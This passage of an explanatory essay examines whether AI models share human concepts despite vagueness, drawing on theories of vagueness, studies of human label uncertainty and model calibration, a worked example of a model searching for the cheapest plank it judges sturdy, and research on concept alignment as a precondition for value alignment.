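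If a model and a person count as speakers of the same language, then under epistemicism they share the same boundary, and one of them is wrong whenever they disagree about a case. But if the model's own usage fixes the meaning of its words, slightly different usage could give it a slightly different boundary. Their concepts would then be arbitrarily close yet different, which Wentworth denies.

*Supervaluationism* holds that there are many acceptable ways to make "heap" precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. It is therefore true that heaps begin at some number of grains, because every precise version has such a number. But it is not true of any particular number that heaps begin there, because the number differs between versions. On this view, a person and a model that accept the same precise versions share a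 concept, and they can give different answers about a borderline case without either being mistaken.

They might also accept somewhat different versions. *Vagueness and the Connectives* (2024) builds on a suggestion by the philosopher Kit Fine that two uses of a language are compatible if nothing true under one conflicts with anything true under the other. Consider three speakers:

| Speaker | Definitely bald | Definitely not bald |
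|---|---|---|
| Ann | up to 1,000 hairs | from 20,000 hairs |
| Ben | up to 15,000 hairs | from 40,000 hairs |
| Cat | up to 25,000 hairs | from 50,000 hairs |

Ann and Ben never contradict each other, and neither do Ben and Cat. But Cat says a man with 22,000 hairs is bald, and Ann says he isn't. We therefore can't sort speakers into groups that each share one concept by checking who contradicts whom, because two people who never contradict a third can still contradict each other.

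*Degree theories* hold that "John is bald" can be partly true, perhaps to degree 0.7. Each step of the sorites paradox is then almost completely true, and the small shortfalls add up. Two people share a concept of baldness if they assign the same degrees, and we can measure how far they differ if they don't. Critics ask what could justify a degree of 0.70 instead of 0.68. They also point out that some cases can't be ranked. If two reddish patches differ in both hue and brightness, for example, perhaps neither is redder than the other.

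Some philosophers hold instead that the boundary moves with the context. Diana Raffman suggests that when people go through a series of shades one by one and switch from "blue" to "not blue", they become inclined to call the few shades just before the switch "not blue" too, even though they have just called them blue. If so, researchers who compare a person's boundary with a model's should present the cases to both in the same order.

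These theories show that a disagreement at the boundary can be an error, a permissible choice, or a small difference in degree. None of them implies that concepts are separate.

### Blurry photographs and ambiguous digits

Image classifiers usually learn from data that gives each picture one correct label, which hides any disagreement among the people who labelled it. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected about 51 answers for each of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. The resulting data set, CIFAR-10H, records how people's answers divided among ten possible labels. People mostly agreed, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives over 80 per cent of the images an uncertainty score below 0.1. It also reports that as classifiers become more accurate, the images they still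 get wrong tend to be ones that people find uncertain, so the remaining errors tend to be near category boundaries.

Classifiers trained in the usual way did not show human-like uncertainty. When Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the full range of human answers, the networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Accuracy rose from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on photographs similar to the training images and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on less familiar ones. The researchers counted zebras as horses and gazelles as deer in the less familiar test, so the correct answers depended on where they drew the category boundaries.

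These photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so much of the uncertainty is probably about what they show. A blurry picture of a deer may look like a horse, but the animal is a deer. When a category is vague, we remain unsure whether something belongs to it even when we can see it clearly, just as people couldn't decide whether to call bookends furniture.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, gradually change random noise until two classifiers label it differently, then ask people what they see. Any answer counts against at least one classifier. The method can distinguish classifiers that behave almost identically on ordinary pictures, because it searches for where their category boundaries differ.

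In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar search to study disagreement among people. They generated handwritten digits that either left one network evenly divided between two answers, such as 3 and 7, or made two networks confidently choose different ones. They used an image generator to keep the digits looking like real handwriting. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images.

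For close to 80 per cent of the images, people gave one of the two intended digits in at least four out of five answers. More than half the images produced some disagreement. This suggests that networks and people find roughly the same digits confusable, but the evidence of disagreement is weaker than it sounds. The researchers counted an image as successfully dividing people if each intended digit got at least 10 per cent of the answers. Images received about six answers each on average, so a single stray answer could meet that standard.

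The networks' uncertainty did not initially match people's. For one network, VGG, the correlation was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after training on the human answers. It may have started low partly because Wei and colleagues chose images that were all hard for networks, which left little variation in the networks' uncertainty to compare. Still, the increase shows that a network can learn which digits people disagree about.

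The researchers then adapted a network to each participant. This improved predictions by about five percentage points over the network trained on everyone, and helped for 241 of the 246 people. People seem to have stable personal boundaries, even for digits. In a follow-up with 18 people, the researchers used these personal networks to generate images on which two particular people should disagree. The pairs gave the two intended answers only about three percentage points more often than before, but when they did disagree, the share of disagreements in the predicted direction rose by about 12 points. The differences between people are real but seem to be small or hard to learn from a few hundred answers each.

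The same approach works with less artificial pictures. Wei and colleagues report consistent results for natural images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the method to facial expressions, with 1,678 images and 66 participants.

### Vague words in language models

Language models often agree with people about clear cases but underestimate how much people vary. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares how people and models use words such as "many" and "a few" for different proportions. The middle half of people's answers for "many" ran from 40 to 80 per cent, compared with a narrower and lower range of 30 to 50 per cent for models that reason before answering. The reasoning models put the words in roughly the same order as people did, but models trained only to follow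 instructions did not. *VAQUUM* (2025) found better results for instruction-trained models, which usually agreed with people more closely than other models did when judging whether such words suit a picture.

Colours show a similar pattern. According to *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, models match people's names for typical colours but differ much more on atypical ones. The models also name the same colour differently depending on the object. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since people's use of words also depends on context.

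Models and people seem to agree more about an emotion when a text expresses it openly. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports correlations between their judgments of 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. Grateful people often say "thank you", while approval is easier to leave implicit. A model could therefore do well on gratitude by recognising a few phrases.

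*STRIVE* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tests sentences at four levels of plausibility, including two intermediate ones. The language model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and when it disagreed, it usually chose a neighbouring level. A model can therefore handle a graded concept about as well as a person can, at least when the scale is already divided into four levels.

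### Searching for the cheapest acceptable case

If a person and a model disagree only about a few borderline cases, how much that matters depends on how someone selects the cases. Suppose a builder asks a model to buy sturdy planks. We score each plank's strength so that ordinary planks follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The builder accepts planks above 0 and the model accepts planks above −0.1, so they disagree about 4 per cent of ordinary planks.

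Now suppose that stronger planks cost more and that the model selects the cheapest plank it classifies as sturdy. The cheapest planks it accepts lie just above −0.1, so if it can search the whole market, it will always select one that the builder would reject. If it searches only a limited number of randomly chosen planks, it will select one that the builder would reject whenever at least one of them falls in the gap between the two boundaries. The table gives the chance of this for the original gap and for one ten times narrower.

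| Planks searched | Model's boundary at −0.1 | Model's boundary at −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 98% | 33% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 98% |

A model whose boundary is ten times closer to the builder's can search about ten times as many planks with the same risk of buying a bad one. Unless the boundaries match exactly, a long enough search will find a plank that the model and the builder classify differently.

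The builder may not lose much, though. The plank the model buys is at most 0.1 below the builder's standard, so it is nearly sturdy enough. This shortfall would matter if something changed abruptly at the boundary, for example, if any plank below the standard would make a floor collapse. Otherwise, separate concepts with slightly different boundaries would make the model's choices only slightly worse.

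This reassurance depends on the planks differing in only one way. Suppose the model also gives a little weight to how glossy a plank looks, and accepts it if

strength + 0.05 × gloss > 0.

If gloss follows the same bell curve and is unrelated to strength, the builder and the model disagree about only 1.6 per cent of ordinary planks. But a supplier could add coats of varnish until a plank was 40 standard deviations glossier than average. The model would then accept the plank even if its strength were just above −2, weaker than about 98 per cent of ordinary planks. The two boundaries are close together for ordinary planks but move far apart for unusual ones, and a search can produce unusual cases that nobody would otherwise meet. Golan and colleagues exploit the same kind of difference with images that begin as noise.

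Claim 1b does not rule this out. It could guarantee that the model's concept is close to the builder's for the kinds of planks both have encountered, but the two concepts might still differ for planks with 40 coats of varnish. We would need to know how closely minds agree about unusual cases as well as common ones.

### Margins, graded labels and questions

One response is to leave a margin. If the model in the simpler example accepts only planks that exceed its boundary by at least 0.2, its effective boundary becomes 0.1. The builder would then accept every plank it buys, but the model would also reject about 8 per cent of the planks the builder would have accepted. This resembles Williamson's condition for knowledge, since the model accepts a plank only if slightly weaker ones would also pass.

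A fixed margin works less well against varnish. Protecting against planks 40 standard deviations glossier than average would require a margin of 2, and the model would then reject nearly 98 per cent of ordinary planks. A better approach would be to limit the search to planks like those on which the builder and the model have already agreed.

Another response is to train the model on graded labels, as Peterson and colleagues did, so that it learns what share of people would accept each case. Someone can then ask for a case that 90 per cent of people would accept. If people's thresholds for "tall" average 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5, as in the encyclopedia's model, that means a man of at least 186.4 centimetres. The right percentage depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly accepting a case is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the model should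 accept only cases with more than a 90 per cent chance of qualifying.

Models may already contain some of the information that graded labels require. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) uses three directions in language models' representations to predict how people's answers split when they sort events into probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable.

Even with graded labels, a search will favour cases whose acceptability the model overestimates. But the consequences are milder if the errors are small. If the model estimates that 90 per cent of people would accept a case and the true share is 85 per cent, most people will still be satisfied.

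A model could also flag borderline cases for a person to decide. Suppose it flags any plank it would accept by a margin of less than 0.2, and the builder checks it. The model would flag 8 per cent of ordinary planks, and the builder would reject half of those. A search for the cheapest plank would nearly always end with a check by the builder instead of a bad purchase.

This works only if the model recognises its own uncertainty, which many models do poorly. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) found that most models that handle images and text confidently answered ambiguous questions when they should have asked for clarification or admitted doubt. Training on examples of suitable responses helped. One way to detect uncertainty is to have a model answer several times and see whether its answers vary. But *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can represent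 an ambiguous image internally with so much confidence that its answers stay similar.

Signs of ambiguity may still be present inside the model. *AmbiSteer* (2026) trains simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B to predict whether a question about an image is ambiguous. The classifiers were right 77.2 per cent of the time on one data set and 93.8 per cent on Jang and Kim's. When they predict ambiguity, the method pushes the model towards a response that acknowledges it. But a question can be ambiguous without involving a borderline case, so these results don't show that a model would ask about a plank when it should.

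People could instead avoid vague words and give the model exact definitions. *Explaining vague language* (2024) discusses the economist Barton Lipman's result that a vague language is never strictly better than a precise one when speakers and listeners use it optimally. Later work described situations in which vague language is strictly better. Even if precise language is just as good in theory, someone has to choose the definition in advance, and a search for the easiest way to satisfy that definition will then find something that barely meets it.

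### Is "justice" like "tree"?

These remedies assume a person knows roughly where the boundary should be. People argue about the boundaries of "justice" and "harm" much more than about those of "tree". In 2021 a commenter suggested to Wentworth that this difference matters for natural abstractions. A mind can learn the human concept of a tree by studying trees, because the concept depends mostly on trees. The human concept of justice may depend more on evolved social instincts and cultural history. Game theory might supply some natural abstractions related to justice, such as reciprocity, but the commenter doubted that evolution had simply chosen from a short list of them.

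Wentworth replied that people's needs affect which abstractions they use, but that the set of abstractions is still approximately discrete. This does not really answer the objection, which was about whether "justice" is in the set at all. Wentworth also agreed with another of the commenter's points, which helps his case more. An otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if influential enough people use it, because other minds then need it to predict what happens. Courts, elections and revolutions depend on what people consider just, so a model trained to predict human behaviour would probably predict better if it learned the concept.

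The model would then be learning how people use the word "justice", and people use it in different ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists "justice" among vague nouns and notes that vagueness can affect more than the position of a threshold. People may also disagree about which features matter and how to weigh them. Suppose we score an action from 0 to 10 for physical injury and for distress, and call it harmful if the weighted average is above 5. If an action scores 2 for injury and 8 for distress, someone who gives injury a weight of 45 per cent would call the action harmful, but someone who gives injury 55 per cent would not. The weight can take any value in between, so the possible concepts of harm form a continuum.

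"Tree" depends on several features too, including height, woodiness and having a single trunk. But these usually occur together, so people who weight them differently will still classify most plants the same way. Injury and distress, which both bear on "harm", often occur separately, as when someone insults a stranger or secretly exposes a neighbour to a dangerous chemical. On this account, "tree" and "harm" differ largely in degree, because their instances cluster more or less strongly.

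People also have reasons to look for cases near the boundary of "harm", as in the search for the cheapest plank. Companies want to know what they can sell, and governments want to know what they can forbid. Hardly anyone gains from finding the smallest thing that counts as a tree. Tax law once gave people a reason to argue over whether a tomato was a vegetable, and we would expect more disputes about trees if people had a similar reason to argue about them.

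Some evidence suggests that models have trouble separating similar moral concepts. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) tests whether models can recognise human values from a list developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Models ranked the right value first 68.3 per cent of the time and in their top three 89.2 per cent of the time. They tended to mistake universalism, a concern for everyone, for benevolence, a concern for the people close to us. Models often chose a value similar to the right one, which should not happen if the values are distinct enough for a rough indication to identify the right one. An AI system that confused universalism with benevolence might favour its user's friends in ways that harm strangers.

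Abstract concepts in general are also harder for models to match. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, and the best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's. Disagreement among people sets an estimated limit of about 0.89, so it does not explain the whole gap.

### Do concepts have to match before values can?

If a model misunderstands what people mean by "harm", it could try to avoid harm and still do things they object to. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues on this basis that AI systems and people must share concepts before they can share values. The paper gives the example of an adult and a young child dividing some juice. The child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. Both may want a fair division, but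 they will disagree about which division is fair because the child has no concept of volume.

An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), makes this argument more precise. It considers an AI system that tries to infer people's values from their behaviour. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise she can walk through it, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

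A better observer infers Alice's preferences and her understanding of the city together. If R stands for her preferences, T̃ for her simplified picture of the city and ζ for the route she takes, the observer calculates

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

Suppose Alice always goes to her favourite among the places she thinks she can reach. She may prefer either place, and she may or may not know about the route, with all four combinations equally likely at first. Her trip to the restaurant rules out only the combination in which she prefers the bakery and knows about the route. The chance that she prefers the bakery therefore falls from one half to one third. If she goes to the bakery on another day, when the street to it is open, she must prefer the bakery and not know about the route.

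Rane and colleagues tested this in simple grid mazes. In the hardest scenario, the simulated person reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The system that modelled only the person's preferences confidently chose the wrong goal, while the one that also modelled the person's understanding chose the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70 per cent identified the right goal in this scenario, compared with at least 98 per cent in the other three. Judgments from the system that modelled both correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the preferences-only system, but these correlations are weak evidence because there were only four scenarios.

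The mazes support the argument for cases where someone lacks a concept altogether. They provide less evidence about boundaries, because each simulated person either understood the shortcuts or didn't. The inference was also easy because there were only two possibilities. If claim 1b is true, an AI system could often work this way, considering a limited list of concepts a person might have. If people's concepts vary continuously, it would have to estimate many weights and thresholds from the same behaviour. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model would be inadequate in the real world, which has countless more features.

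Their paper also gives a limit on how much a mismatch can cost. The loss from ignoring the person's understanding is at most

γR / (1 − γ)² × d,

where R is the largest possible reward at any step, γ is how much the next step counts relative to the present one, and d is the largest difference between the person's picture of what an action will do and what it really does. Suppose R is 1 and the person is wrong about 1 per cent of the probability, which makes d equal to 0.02. If γ is 0.9, the loss can be at most 1.8, out of a possible range of 20. If γ is 0.99, the limit rises to 198 out of 200, so it offers almost no protection. A small difference in understanding is therefore fairly safe in short tasks, but it could matter a great deal when an AI system plans far ahead.

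Concepts do not have to match perfectly to be useful. *Concept Alignment* notes that one person may picture a sweet red apple and another a sour green one, yet they can still talk about apples. People have more trouble with "love" and "democracy", but they can discuss what they mean and adjust. Rane and colleagues want AI systems to take part in this process and keep adapting to the people they work with. For contested concepts, continued adaptation may matter more than matching a boundary at the start. Courts revise the practical limits of such concepts case by case, so a model that exactly copied today's boundary for "harm" would become less accurate as the law changed.
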